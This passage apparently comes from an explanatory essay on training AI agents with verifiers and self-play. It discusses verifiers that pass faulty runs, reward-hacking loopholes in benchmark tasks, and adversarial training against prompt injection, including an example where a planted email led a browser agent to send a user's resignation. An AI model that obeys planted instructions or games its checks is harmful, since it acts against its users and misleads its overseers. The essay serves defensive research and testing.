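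*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains a model on two versions of the same interface and penalises it when it would act differently in each. The penalty is separate from the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for being consistently wrong. Because the penalty depends on the model's choices rather than their outcomes, the model could still learn from it when every attempt succeeds.

Adding faults at random during training seems to be of limited help. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained small models on tools with deliberately varied faults. The accuracy of the best one listed still fell from 65.8% to 49.2% when servers returned errors, and to 49.7% when the tools' formats changed.

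### Mistakes the verifier misses

A verifier that passes some failures limits what training can achieve. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly in 80 attempts out of 100. In another 15, it makes an error that the verifier catches. In the remaining five, it finishes the job but deletes a phone number, and the verifier passes these attempts because it never checks the number.

The verifier passes 85 of these attempts. If training removes every error the verifier can detect and makes the passing attempts more common in proportion, the agent will pass every time but still delete the phone number in about 6% of attempts (5/85). Its measured success rate will be 100%, its true rate 94%, and its chance of ten correct runs in a row about 55%. Further training on this task would change nothing, because every attempt already passes.

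The result could be worse if the faulty method is easier. An agent that skips a safety check may finish in fewer steps. Under a step limit, its faulty attempts would then pass more often than its careful ones, so training would make the fault more common.

In practice, judges can make many mistakes. On Linux, about a third of the attempts that Sumyk and Kosovan's judge marked as successful had failed, and it rejected about half of the true successes. Their agent still improved greatly, so a poor judge can help a weak agent, although a strong agent needs a much better judge.

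Wrongly rejected successes become the larger problem as the agent improves. Suppose an agent succeeds in 990 of 1,000 attempts, and its judge is wrong 6% of the time, about the error rate of ACuRL's judge. The judge rejects about 59 successes and nine of the ten failures, so around 86% of the attempts that training discourages were correct. If the judge's errors are random, training updates still move the agent in the right direction on average, but the agent needs far more attempts to learn.

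Liu and colleagues note that Explorer-Zero's checks, which compare final states, measure whether the solver completed a task but not whether the task was safe or appropriate. An agent could therefore become very consistent at tasks that a careful assistant would question.

### Narrow and unrealistic practice

Even with a perfect verifier, an agent becomes dependable only in the situations it practises, and proposers tend to narrow the range of these situations over time. During Explorer-Zero's training on AppWorld, the average number of different app functions per task fell from 5.9 to 5.2, and fewer tasks involved several apps.

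The subtask reward appears to slow this narrowing. On a related measure, the variety of functions per task fell by 18% with the subtask reward and 26% without it. The number of apps that supplied information for later steps fell by 30% with the reward and 52% without it. The parts of each task also became more connected, so practice became deeper but narrower. That may be worthwhile for raising an average score, but rare failures often come from unusual combinations.

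Realism is another weakness. *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks written by a language model tend to have unrealistic materials, shallow workflows and openings for reward hacking. A shallow task, such as renaming a photo and then changing a font, can have many steps but give agents no practice in keeping track of connected information, which is what they most often fail at on long tasks.

Removing loopholes took considerable work even in human-written tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes checks for ways to earn credit by exploiting files, programming interfaces, browser storage or project metadata. These checks included manual reviews and hostile tests written by coding agents. A team can do this for 108 tasks, but a self-play run may generate thousands, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

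Generated tasks can still help despite these problems. CUA-Gym's model-written tasks improved its agents' scores by about ten points, and the models that write tasks have improved since OSWorld 2.0 tried them. But practice can raise an agent's average score without covering the expired logins, half-loaded pages and contradictory emails that cause occasional failures in real work.

### Training against an attacker

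In adversarial self-play, one model looks for the other's weaknesses. For a browser agent, the training might work as follows:

1. The attacker plants misleading text in a page or email.
2. The agent attempts the user's task and comes across the text.
3. A verifier checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and whether it completed the user's task.
4. The attacker earns reward if the agent obeyed it. The agent earns reward for completing the task without obeying.
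5. Training updates both models, and the attacker looks for a new weakness.

The agent has to earn reward for the user's task as well, or it could learn to resist attacks by refusing to read anything.

This method avoids some of the problems that arise when the agent's success rate is near 100%. An ordinary proposer gets less reward as that rate rises, but an attacker gets more reward the more often the agent fails. Suppose the agent resists 99% of randomly chosen attacks. A group of eight attempts would then usually contain no failure, and so give no training signal. If the attacker learns to write pages that the agent resists only 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups would give no signal.

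Verification is often easier too. A program can more reliably check whether the agent sent a file to a forbidden address than judge whether a report is good.

In December 2025, OpenAI described using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. This attacker could try each draft on a simulated agent, study the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. In one example, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found this way, and this version recognised the planted email and alerted the user. One example doesn't show how much safer the agent became overall.

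*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trained an attacker and an agent together. The agent trained against the latest attacker and all earlier versions of it, so that it would still resist old attacks. On simulated browser tasks, attacks succeeded less often against the trained agent than against the original model, and the trained agent completed more of its users' tasks.

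Training also suffers when the attacker is too strong. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a model rarely recovers from a corrupted context, each update is noisy because it depends on very few successes, often only one. The agent learns most from attacks that it resists some of the time.

The agent learns to resist only the kinds of attack that its opponent can produce. A trained attacker may keep repeating one trick that works, much as CompassPlay's proposer learned to copy theorems, and miss a quite different attack that a human might find. Security researchers have defeated agents that withstood hundreds of scripted attacks, and a trained attacker could miss the same weaknesses that the scripts missed.

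The same approach might work for ordinary failures. The opponent could delay a page, move a button or send an email that changes the task, rather than plant instructions. It would earn reward when the agent makes a mistake, but it would need limits, because otherwise it could win by making the task impossible. One way to enforce these limits would be to require a second agent to complete the altered task first.
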